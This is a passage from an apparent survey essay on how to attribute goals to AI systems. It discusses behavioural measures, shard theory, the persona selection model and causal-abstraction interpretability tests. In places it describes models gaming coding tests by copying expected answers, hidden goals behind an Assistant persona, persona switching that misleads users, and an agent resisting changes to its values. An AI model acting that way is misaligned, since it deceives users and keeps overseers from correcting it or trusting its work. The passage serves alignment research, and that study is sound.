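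A low score could also mean that the model is pursuing a different goal. The formula measures effort towards the goal in the prompt, and training may have given the model other goals, such as keeping its answers short. A model that measures each block once could be putting little effort into building towers, or it could be trying to be brief. The authors acknowledge this and compare it to an animal that trades off food against energy.

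### One behaviour, many pairs of goal and planner

The choice between laziness and brevity is an example of a general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) is about how a machine might learn what people want, but its mathematics applies to any agent. The paper splits an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $p(R)=\pi$. For any behaviour $\pi$ and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce $\pi$ regardless.

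The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and find that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner just produces this behaviour.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does at each moment, and it succeeds perfectly.
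- The agent wants to avoid doing exactly what it does at each moment, and it fails perfectly.

The sensible explanation, with realistic goals and realistic biases, probably takes a longer program, though they argue this informally rather than prove it. They do show that reversing both the goals and the way the mouse acts on them makes the program barely any longer. If "wants cheese, and is good at getting what it wants" fits the mouse, then so does "hates cheese, and is equally good at getting what it hates". More observation doesn't help, because both descriptions predict the same choice in every maze.

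The reversed pair is harmless if the aim is only to predict the mouse. It matters when someone tries to help the mouse or gives its goal to a better planner, because acting on one description would provide cheese and acting on the other would remove it.

People get around this problem by relying on what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are shared ideas about sensible behaviour that cannot be derived from observation alone. Both measures above make such assumptions. MEG allows planners to differ only in the value of $\beta$. Everitt and colleagues assume that models show their full ability on the small tasks. Dennett can accept the result, since on his view treating a system as rational is part of attributing a goal to it. But an observer cannot discover both a system's goal and how rational it is from behaviour alone.

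### Known goals in new settings

Even a correct description of an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour, because what the agent does also depends on its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) start from Dennett's idea that a bear hibernates *as if* it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. They ask what such as-if beliefs imply about behaviour in settings where nobody has observed the agent. Their assumptions favour the observer, who knows the agent's goal, can assume that it chooses the action it believes is best, and knows that its beliefs about the effects of its actions were accurate in training.

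In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments to keep as many patients well as possible. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. The AI knows exactly how each treatment turns out among its training patients, but it now meets patients who take a second drug that holds blood pressure at one fixed value. Two different models of the disease fit all the training data. Under the first, treatment 1 keeps 80 per cent of the new patients well and treatment 0 keeps 20 per cent well, so an AI with this model picks treatment 1. Under the second, the figures are 40 and 80 per cent, so an AI with this model picks treatment 0. No amount of observation during training would distinguish the two AIs.

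Bellot and colleagues work out exactly when an observer can rule a choice out. In this example, the smallest advantage that the AI could see in treatment 1 over treatment 0 is

$$\Delta_{\min}=P_1(z,\text{well})+P_0(z,\text{unwell})-1$$

where $z$ is the fixed blood pressure value, and $P_1(z,\text{well})$ is the share of training patients on treatment 1 who had that value and did well. If the result is above zero, the AI will not choose treatment 0. Here it is $0.4+0.2-1=-0.4$, and the same sum for the other treatment is $-0.8$, so neither can be ruled out. In fact the outcomes hardly matter. Only 40 per cent of the training patients had this blood pressure value, so the two shares could never have added up to more than 0.8. The new setting was too rare in training.

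Watching the agent in several settings narrows the range of possible behaviour. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, they can't rule out any choice, whatever the training data. Behaviour in the new setting is also unconstrained if the AI has learned a stand-in for the patients' health and nobody knows how closely the two are related. If the two agree at least 90 per cent of the time when a patient is well, the lower limits in the example become $-0.64$ and $-0.82$.

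Developers like to give descriptions such as "it aims to be fair". Suppose this means that, by the AI's own model of the world, a patient's expected outcome would be the same if the patient belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with this belief and with beliefs far from it, so behaviour alone cannot confirm that an AI aims to be fair in this sense. Behaviour reveals somewhat more about harm, if a choice counts as harming a patient when another choice would have left that patient better off. It limits how much harm the AI can believe its choices cause, though it does not fix the exact amount.

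These limits do not refute the pattern view, since the AI would still do one thing or the other if it met the new patients. They apply to anyone who treats a good record as the whole pattern.

### Whether any measure is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that neither behaviour nor internals can give an objective measure of goal-directedness. Some of their examples are problems only for a particular formula. In one, the mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so every route is equally good and looking for cheese is indistinguishable from wandering about. A stone that craves cheese but cannot move presents the same difficulty. MEG gives zero in both cases, and Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then the highest score available, so all behaviours come out equally directed at the cheese. But MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence a setting provides,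 and an empty grid provides none. The mouse may still want cheese, and the way to find out is to put some in the grid. The formula of Everitt and colleagues does worse in the empty grid, because it divides zero by zero.

The case of two mice in one grid is more serious in practice. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects of it. The causal diagrams behind MEG assume that an agent's surroundings don't respond to its plans, and methods that drop this assumption quickly require too much computation to be practical. Language models interact with people and other programs, so this restricts the formula's use, though it doesn't show that a mouse among rivals has no goal.

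The granularity problem applies to every account. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might want the cheese only if it can eat it today, or it might be satisfied with legally owning it. Any description that fits the behaviour so far will have a variant, with one more condition, that fits it too. Experiments can settle some of these questions, as the grid world with four goal squares did, but some finer distinction always remains untested. Looking inside the network doesn't remove the problem, because a part that responds to cheese also responds to this cheese, and an investigator still has to decide which conditions to vary.

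Their criticism of classifiers that read a network's internals is aimed at Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, who began with a behavioural idea. They ask how much more likely a policy is to arise from picking a goal at random and pursuing it than from picking actions at random:

$$G(\pi_0)=\frac{P(\pi_0\mid\text{random goal})}{P(\pi_0\mid\text{random actions})}=\frac{q}{1-q}$$

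If the two sources are equally common, $q$ is the probability that $\pi_0$ came from the first source, and a classifier can learn to estimate this probability from examples. A stricter version compares goals that reward only a few situations with goals that reward many, because an agent has to plan further ahead when rewards are rare.

Xu and Rivera then made the same comparison in the language model Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned copies of it on maths problems, some with feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word) and others with feedback on a single random token, and trained a classifier to tell the copies apart by their activations. When tested on copies fine-tuned on a second set of problems, the classifier gave higher scores to those with sparser feedback, and copies with feedback on ten tokens received scores in between. Its accuracy was above 70 per cent for the copies with full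 feedback, a result they call preliminary.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that such a classifier generalises from examples that its makers have labelled as goal-directed, without an exact criterion for the label. The objection damages this experiment because the classifier detects how the researchers spread the feedback, and the language model results don't show that a copy with feedback on one random token pursues a goal any more than the other copies do. Their earlier point, that very different networks can serve the same goal, is a problem for anyone who looks for goals inside networks, but not for Dennett, who never required the insides to match. A later section discusses how far internal explanations can be unique.

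Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and the framework used to model it. That seems right, but less follows from it than their title suggests. Once an observer has fixed the variables and the settings, the fit is not a matter of taste. For the mouse in the corridor, "it seeks the cheese" beats chance by 0.37 nats per choice. "It goes left" scores zero, because the mouse follows the cheese and the cheese is on the left only half the time. Another observer could test "it seeks yellow things" and would get the same 0.37 as long as the cheese is the only yellow thing there, but neither observer can make "it goes left" the better forecast. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings, so the remaining dispute is mostly about whether to call the score a property of the mouse.

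If a description of a system's objective is justified by how well it predicts behaviour, it should be tested where prediction is hard, in settings unlike those that suggested it. For many systems, developers cannot try those settings in advance, so even a follower of Dennett has a practical reason to look inside the network. MacDermott and colleagues expect that knowing a network's algorithm could reveal which outcomes to measure and which goals would persist in a new setting. Arghal and colleagues combine behavioural and internal evidence in their tests.

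## The view that training produces many drives or a character

Someone who searched the mouse's network for its objective might find several structures that affect where it goes, but no single criterion that determines all its moves. Two proposed accounts of how this could happen are shard theory, which concerns agents trained by reward, and the persona selection model, which concerns language models.

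### What reward does to a network

In *Shard Theory*, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) describe an agent's values as a collection of drives, which they call shards. A shard is a computation that past rewards have strengthened and that influences decisions in certain contexts. Their standard example is a baby that tastes juice. The sweetness triggers a reward signal in the baby's brain, which strengthens whatever led it to drink, and eventually the baby reaches for a juice pouch when it sees one. The shard concerns juice, as the baby understands it, not the reward signal itself.

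Alex Turner gave the main argument for this picture in *Reward is not the optimization target*. It applies to policy-gradient training, a common form of training by reward. After each run, the simplest algorithm of this kind changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,R\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the network gave to the action it took at step $t$, $R$ is the total reward for the run, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the change. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which the weights must move to make that action more likely. The reward only scales the change, and the network never receives it as an input. When the mouse reaches the cheese, $R$ is 1 and every move of that run becomes slightly more likely. When it fails, $R$ is 0 and the weights stay as they are.

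Suppose that early in training the mouse happens to reach the corner. The update strengthens the computations behind its moves, perhaps a tendency to go up and right at forks, or to approach a nearby yellow patch. These tendencies then lead to cheese more often, and later updates strengthen them further. An update could strengthen a desire for reward only if that desire were already influencing the mouse's moves, and an untrained network contains nothing about reward. Turner illustrates this with an agent that learns to put away rubbish in a blue room. The agent sees blue walls each time it succeeds, but nobody expects it to value blue walls, and Turner sees no better reason to expect it to value reward.

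Turner disagrees with the common reply that training must produce agents that seek high reward because it selects for high reward. In the mouse's mazes, training selects just as strongly for reaching the corner, so Turner thinks the same argument would imply that training must produce agents that seek the corner.

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will end up with the most rewarding behaviour, but they assume that the agent tries every option often enough, which real agents don't do. Turner observes that people who have never taken cocaine can go on avoiding it, however rewarding it would be. A capable agent might deliberately avoid trying a rewarding option. For example, if a mouse understood that pressing a reward button would train it to press buttons and neglect cheese, its existing interest in cheese would be a reason not to press the button.

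Turner defines a reward optimizer by its behaviour, as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. He claims that ordinary training won't make reward an agent's main motive. If he is right, "it maximises its score" describes the training process but is a poor guide to what is inside the network.

*When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports an objection to the argument's scope by the writer Gwern Branwen, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. AlphaZero is a difficult case for Turner because it plays board games by searching ahead for winning moves, and its training rewards winning. Turner restricted his argument to methods without such planning. He suspects that whether reward is the target depends on how much of a system's computation is search at run time.

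Language models raise another difficulty because they learn about reward from text before anyone trains them with it. Turner has conceded that his argument from the untrained network fails for them, and he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that standard training won't produce it spontaneously. A model that passes a coding test by copying the expected answers into its program may be exploiting a badly specified task without caring about the reward signal, so its behavior doesn't refute his prediction. But he admits that researchers have no reliable way to distinguish this from reward-seeking. A model that writes "to get higher reward" in its reasoning may mean only that it wants to do well.

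### Whether the drives merge

The main objection to shard theory is that a collection of drives may be a passing stage. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, describes in *Value systematization* how an agent could come to represent its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Utilitarians similarly treat ordinary moral intuitions as instances of a concern for welfare. An AI that values curiosity, access to tools and a stock of resources might come to treat all three as forms of gaining power. Ngo expects some pressure towards this because neural networks tend to favour simple solutions that cover many cases.

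Ngo also describes pressures against systematizing values. Training changes a network's representations gradually, which tends to preserve existing values. A broad value can also become narrower. If an AI that wants resources is trained only in environments where money is the sole resource, wanting money earns just as much reward and may be simpler to represent. Ngo doesn't predict which pressures will be stronger, and he thinks AIs may systematize their values much less than people do.

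Nate Soares raises a related worry in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, a response to Turner's plan for training an AI that cares about diamonds. He argues that the result depends heavily on how the AI settles conflicts between its drives once it starts to reflect on them. For example, some people who could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one could still drop a nuclear bomb. Somebody who noticed this inconsistency might come to care more about distant strangers or less about the people nearby. An AI's interest in diamonds could disappear through similar reflection, even if it had been strong during training.

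Turner replies that an agent that understands its own training will try to prevent changes to what it values, and that its drives can settle into a compromise, which he calls a "values handshake", in which each keeps some influence. This gives the drive toward diamonds a chance of surviving. It is less convincing as a defence of separate drives, because the compromise might itself be a single criterion with a term for each drive, and shard theorists sometimes describe it that way. If it is a single criterion, shard theory would explain where a capable agent's objective came from. The objective would combine old drives, so knowing the reward would not be enough to reconstruct it.

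A more basic weakness is that shard theorists have no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. An observer who can add a new drive for every situation can describe any behaviour. The theory therefore has little content without evidence from inside the network, which is one reason Turner moved from theory to experiments on a maze-solving network.

### A character that the network portrays

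*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) begins with what a network needs to predict text. In one example, a language model continues a story about Linda, who wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model has him write a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, the network needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Pre-training on a vast amount of text teaches it to simulate many such characters, or personas. Marks and colleagues say the idea is older than their paper, but they named it and collected the evidence.

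A conversation with a chatbot is also a document. Developers lay it out as a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and the network fills in the Assistant's lines. A model that has only learned to predict text can already do this tolerably if the document begins with examples of a helpful assistant. Post-training then refines the character. Marks and colleagues compare the process to updating on evidence. If $c$ is a possible character, $x$ a user's message and $y$ the reply that developers train the model to give, then

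$$P(c\mid x,y)\propto P(y\mid x,c)\,P(c)$$

On this view, training a network on a reply makes the characters who would have given that reply more probable. In an invented example, a network initially assigns 90 per cent probability to a careful Assistant, 9 per cent to a careless one and 1 per cent to a malicious one. Developers then train it on a program with an unrequested security hole, which these characters would write 1, 20 and 50 per cent of the time, respectively. Their probabilities become about 28, 56 and 16 per cent. Researchers have found that training on insecure code can make a model express malice in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues use this kind of updating as an analogy and think a literal version is too strong.

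On this account, "it aims to be helpful and honest" is a statement about the Assistant. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose goals people can discuss although he isn't real. The description can be true of the character without being true of the network, just as Shakespeare could write about Hamlet's desire for revenge without sharing it. The network would still represent the goal, so a probe might find it there. In Chalmers's terms, an investigator would have to ask both which attitude the network represents and whose it is.

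Even a goal that a model states in its own reasoning may come from fiction. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Paperclips are a stock example in discussions of AI takeover, and it is hard to see what in post-training could have rewarded an interest in them. More plausibly, the network supplied the kind of goal an AI in a story would have.

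### How much the character explains

Developers who understood the Assistant completely might still be surprised by the whole system. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has goals besides the Assistant's, and they describe two extreme answers. In one, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. People often picture such a network as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. Its goals could be quite unlike a person's, and it might stop playing the Assistant in an unfamiliar situation. In the other, the network is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs. It computes what the Assistant would do and has no preferences about the outcome, so every goal in the system is the Assistant's.

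A system could also pursue a goal that none of its characters has, even without a shoggoth behind them. Suppose developers reward a model for keeping users in conversation, and it learns to switch personas whenever a user seems bored. The switching serves a goal that no persona needs to have. Or suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, and developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could portray an Alice who lies. It could also portray Alice most of the time and switch to Bob for questions about the Olympics, which would mislead the user although neither character lies. A reader of the post suggested testing whether a probe trained on the Assistant's lies would detect this second kind of deception.

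Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the character to explain most of a model's behaviour. Post-training may mainly draw out abilities that the network already has. And a network that can simulate many kinds of agent has little need to develop a new kind from scratch, much as evolution adapted existing forelimb bones for new uses. Both reasons could weaken as developers do more post-training. Networks have learned to play Go at a superhuman level from random weights and without human games, so training by reward can produce goal-directed behaviour without a persona to reuse. Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account predicting behaviour less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they expect that it might later.

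In one experiment, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin toss will decide its task. Heads means a simple probability problem, and tails means writing a program to help poison a city's water. The text stops just before the user reports the result, and the model has to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and the sides swapped, the model strongly favoured the result that led to the task the Assistant prefers. Before post-training, the same model usually stayed near 50 per cent.

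The network was writing the user's words here, so a pure simulator of a fair coin should have favoured neither side. The result counts against the strictest version of the operating-system view. It is compatible with a looser version in which the Assistant's traits also affect whatever else the network writes. It also fits the shoggoth view if the network has acquired the Assistant's preferences. Other behaviour counts against a strong shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file, much as a model without post-training would. Marks and colleagues conclude that such observations do not settle the question.

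In the online discussion of the post, one reader criticized this flexibility. The reader pointed out that most people who write insecure code are careless, so if a model trained on such code had stayed friendly, supporters could have counted that as a success too. One author replied that the code in the experiment was too blatantly insecure to pass for ordinary carelessness, and that the relevant question is whether malice becomes more common than it was before training. The invented figures above support this reply, since malice becomes about sixteen times as probable even though carelessness remains the most likely explanation. The reader's broader complaint still has merit, because surprising predictions made in advance would be better evidence than explanations of known results.

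Another reader questioned the separation between the Assistant and the network. With enough training by reward, the Assistant might no longer resemble any character in the pre-training text, and the network might no longer be much like a text predictor. It would then be unclear what it means for a goal to belong to one and not the other. This seems to be the most serious problem for the account's future, because people can reason about the Assistant as a character only while it resembles characters they know. A third objection was that the resemblance is already overstated. Unlike most human characters, language models write whole files of code without tiring and begin each session with no memory of the last.

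Marks and colleagues caution that representations inside a network that survive from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than those that develop later. If so, current tools will detect the former and miss the latter, and the persona account will look more complete than it is.

### What the three views predict

Shard theory suggests that an investigator would find several drives inside the network, while the persona selection model suggests a character, which can have one overriding goal, as Hamlet does. The table lists what each view implies for the questions in the next five sections. The entries are inferences from the views, since their defenders have not made predictions on every point.

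| Question | An objective is a part of the network | An objective is a pattern in behaviour | Training produces drives or a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do tests of correspondence give a unique answer? | They should, once an investigator has found the mechanism that selects actions. | They need not, because very different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. | The answer may change with the situation or with the character that the network is portraying. |
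| Do small agents contain their goals? | Those that search do, and editing the criterion should redirect them. | They can have goals even if nothing inside represents the goal. | They contain several partial influences, such as one towards cheese and one towards the corner. |
| Can researchers recover a planted objective? | Yes, in principle, even while the model hides it. | Yes, if they find situations in which it changes behaviour. | Yes, if it has become a trait of the Assistant. A goal that no character has would be harder to find. |
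| Do descriptions of a model's character pick out what drives it? | Only if the traits correspond to criteria that the network uses to select actions. | Yes, to the extent that they predict behaviour in new settings. | Largely, for the Assistant. They miss any goals that the network has apart from it. |
| How much detail does a useful description need? | Enough to specify the criterion, including its errors. | As much as improves the forecast. | A list of drives and their triggers for a small agent, or a character sketch for an assistant. |

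## What a test of correspondence measures and whether its answer is unique

To find out whether a description of a network's objectives matches its internal workings, researchers need a test that the description could fail. The most developed test comes from the theory of causal abstraction. A researcher writes the description as a small model of causes and effects, makes matching changes to that model and to the network, and compares the results. Geiger, Lu and colleagues brought the method to neural networks in the 2021 paper *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*.

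### From a description to a number

Suppose the mouse stands at a fork with the cheese somewhere to its left or right, and the description is "it heads for the cheese". The small causal model needs only one variable, the side $S$ that the cheese is on, between the picture of the maze and the mouse's turn. The model's rule is that the mouse turns towards $S$. The model for a mouse that avoids cheese would have the same variable but the opposite rule.

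Next, the researcher chooses an alignment map $\phi$, which specifies which activations stand for $S$. The simplest map selects a group of neurons. But single neurons are seldom enough, so the map may first convert the list of activations $h$ into a new list of the same length, in which a few entries stand for $S$. The conversion must be reversible because the researcher will change those entries and then convert the list back.

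The test itself is the interchange intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a long statement of the theory, calls the input that the network is processing the base and the input that supplies the replacement the source. With $h_b$ for the activations on the base maze and $h_s$ for those on the source maze, the network continues from

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\phi_S(h_s),\ \phi_{\text{rest}}(h_b)\big)$$

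and makes a turn. The researcher makes the same swap in the small model by replacing the value of $S$ in the base maze with its value in the source maze. The small model then predicts a turn towards the side where the source maze has its cheese. Repeating this over a set $D$ of pairs gives the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network and the small model make the same turn:

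$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[N_\phi(b\leftarrow s)=A(b\leftarrow s)\big]$$

Here $N_\phi(b\leftarrow s)$ is the network's turn after the swap, $A(b\leftarrow s)$ is the small model's turn, and the bracket equals 1 if the two turns match and 0 otherwise.

This number can differ between networks that behave identically. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network that answers correctly on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. The causal model has two intermediate variables and there are sixteen ordered pairs of inputs, so 32 swaps are possible. The network disagreed with the model on six of them, for an accuracy of 81.25%. Further training on the swaps raised this to 100% without changing any of the four answers.

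In early work, researchers had to guess which neurons corresponded to which variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* lists this as a clear limitation, since a wrong guess can miss structure that is there. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) replaced the guess with an algorithm that adjusts the map to maximize the number of swaps that come out as the small model predicts. In this method, the map must be a rotation of the space of activations. Using rotations, researchers found structure they had missed with groups of single neurons. The search also changes what the result is evidence of, because the algorithm selects the map for the same success that the researcher then reports.

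*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes a related test. An interchange intervention makes a change that should alter the behaviour, whereas causal scrubbing makes every change that should leave it the same. Suppose certain activations encode which side the cheese is on, and nothing else in that layer matters. A researcher can then replace those activations with ones from any other maze that has its cheese on the same side, and replace everything else in the layer with activations from a maze picked at random. The mouse should still turn towards the cheese. If the chosen activations actually do nothing, the mouse will follow the random maze and turn the wrong way about half the time.

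Redwood Research acknowledges that the test cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis. The test checks whether the activations sort inputs into the same groups as the named variable does, and different variables can produce the same groups. For example, "the side with the cheese" and "the side with something yellow" give the same groups in any maze where the cheese is the only yellow thing.

### Swaps that cannot fail

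An accuracy figure also depends on which swaps the researcher makes. Suppose 80 of 100 swaps at the fork come out as predicted, but in 50 of the swaps the base and source mazes have their cheese on the same side, so the description predicts no change. As long as the mouse normally turns towards the cheese, a swap that did nothing would match the prediction in all 50.

| Mazes in the swap | Swaps | Matches | Matches if the swap did nothing |
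|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese on the same side | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Cheese on opposite sides | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 50 |

Only the 50 swaps between opposite sides are informative, and 30 of those match, so the relevant rate is 60% rather than 80%. This shows that the swap has some effect, but the conflicting activations may merely confuse the mouse, so that it turns at random. Random turns would match 25 times on average, and 30 times or more in about one experiment out of ten. So 60% is poor evidence that the mouse uses these activations to locate the cheese.

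If a share $u$ of the swaps predict no change and all of those match, and a share $a$ of the others match, the overall accuracy is

$$\mathrm{IIA}=u+(1-u)\,a$$

With $u=0.5$ and $a=0.6$, this gives the 80% above. If 90 of the 100 swaps had been between mazes with cheese on the same side, the same weak effect would have given 96% accuracy.

Even a perfect score on informative swaps would not isolate an objective such as a preference for cheese. The cheese's side varies between mazes, but the preference is the same in every maze, so no swap between mazes can change it. A perfect score would mean only that the network acts on the cheese's position as a cheese-seeker would.

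### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers may use any alignment map they like, passing the test means nothing. For any algorithm that solves a task and any network that solves it too, some map makes the two agree on every interchange intervention. The proof relies on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if an endless one, as strings of text and digital images do.
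- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

None of these is far-fetched. Sutter and colleagues show that, if one ignores rounding, the second holds with probability 1 for freshly initialised transformers (the design behind most language models). The third can fail in theory, though large language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

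An absurd algorithm shows why the result holds. Suppose a procedure notes whether a maze has an odd number of walls, then counts the walls again. It turns towards the cheese if the two answers match and away from it if they don't. In ordinary runs the answers always match, so the procedure always finds the cheese. If a researcher replaces the note with one from another maze, the procedure predicts a turn away from the cheese whenever one maze has an odd number of walls and the other an even number. The network may never count walls, but its activations still determine the whole maze, so a flexible enough map can recover the number of walls from them. The network also has activations that lead to each turn, so the map can convert the values that result from any swap into activations that produce the turn the procedure predicts.

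The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any physical object implements almost any program if any mapping from physical states to computational states is good enough. Chalmers answered that the object's parts must also affect one another in the way the program requires. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes the new theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because causal abstraction already requires causes and effects to match and still rules nothing out.

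A proof that a map exists doesn't mean that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could find one in practice. They trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for example whether both pairs match. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. When the maps were rotations, this algorithm fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse, which seemed to show where in the network the computation happens. When the maps were flexible and non-linear, which are themselves neural networks, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly and the difference between layers disappeared. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy on the same network before training, when its weights were random.

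They repeated the exercise on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The model reads, for example, that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to somebody, and must answer "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the two names recur. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet the non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The largest model began to answer correctly at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly from step zero.

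An untrained model can't identify who got the mango. The network supplied little more than a scrambled copy of its input, and the map did the rest of the computation. Because these models don't solve the task, they also violate the fifth assumption, so in practice the problem extends to cases the theorem doesn't cover. There was an exception in the comparison task, where one algorithm, which copies the first object into its internal variable, stayed near 50% accuracy with every map. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear maps were too small for this algorithm, because the network does seem to encode the object.

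### Counting the explanations of one small network

The problem also arises with simple maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found it using maps that only sort the activations of a few neurons into zeros and ones, in networks small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program could compute this as "either, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers asked whether the usual criteria would pick out one such procedure.

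One study tested the two strategies that interpretability researchers use. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that does the job without the rest, and then work out what its neurons compute. This produced 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, which gave 45,543 explanations in all. The second strategy is to start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. The study tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways to match one of them to parts of the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

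Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the other. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one circuit with one reading. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the count, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four functions. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

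These counts overstate the disagreement for anyone interested in objectives. Two circuits that differ by one neuron count as two explanations, and so does the same algorithm found in two places. Location matters to an engineer who wants to monitor or edit the network, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions does not establish where each variable is represented. But someone who asks what the mouse pursues usually doesn't need to know which neurons are involved. A bigger problem for that person is that two different algorithms both passed with perfect scores.

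A fair objection is that a function with four possible inputs gives a test few chances to rule out wrong explanations. A language model has vastly more inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail, but it also has vastly more candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, though they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale should have to show why.

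### Allowing only linear maps

If unrestricted maps prove nothing, the obvious remedy is to restrict them. Most researchers already use linear maps because they hypothesize that networks encode features as directions in activation space. The Pythia experiments give this practice some support. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn the intuition into an argument. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to believe that the features are linear, which has to be judged case by case. Small recurrent networks that repeat sequences have learned clearly non-linear codes, which a linear map would miss.

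The more serious trouble is that linear maps can invent structure too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe how, and a version of their argument fits the mouse at the fork. Suppose that in all the test mazes, red walls go with cheese on the right and grey walls with cheese on the left. One direction in the activations records the colour, with $w=1$ for red and $w=-1$ for grey, and no later layer uses it. Another direction decides the turn, with $t=1$ for right and $t=-1$ for left, and the network sets it by looking at the cheese. Now take the linear map

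$$z_1=w,\qquad z_2=t-w$$

and let $z_1$ stand for the variable "colour of the walls". Swapping in $z_1$ from a source maze while keeping $z_2$ from the base maze, and then converting back, gives

$$t'=t_b+(w_s-w_b)$$

In a grey maze the mouse would go left, with $t_b=-1$. A swap from a red maze adds 2, so $t'=1$ and the mouse goes right. The reverse swap sends it left. The description "it turns right when the walls are red" correctly predicts the result of every swap, and half of the swaps are informative. But the description is wrong about the mechanism, since the network never uses the colour. The map has tied a direction that doesn't affect the turn to one that does, and the swap changes the one that does.

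The paper's theorem shows that an invertible linear map can do this when the activations separate the inputs clearly along one direction, some other direction controls the output, and the gaps are wide enough compared with the scatter. A second theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions. In one experiment, the researchers made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control the number of its verb in Pythia-1b. Swapping in activations from a sentence about a woman shifted the model from "is" towards "are". The number of an English verb does not depend on its subject's gender, so there is no reason for a competent model to compute this relationship.

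The second experiment is more troubling than the first because it tested a hypothesis that researchers had seriously proposed. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and it might do so by recording whether to carry a one. Rotations alone could not find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible map, a rotation followed by a linear change to two dimensions, could. When the researchers deleted those two dimensions, however, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model does not rely on those dimensions to add, but it is not proof, because networks sometimes compensate for deleted parts. The model might also still carry ones in some non-linear form.

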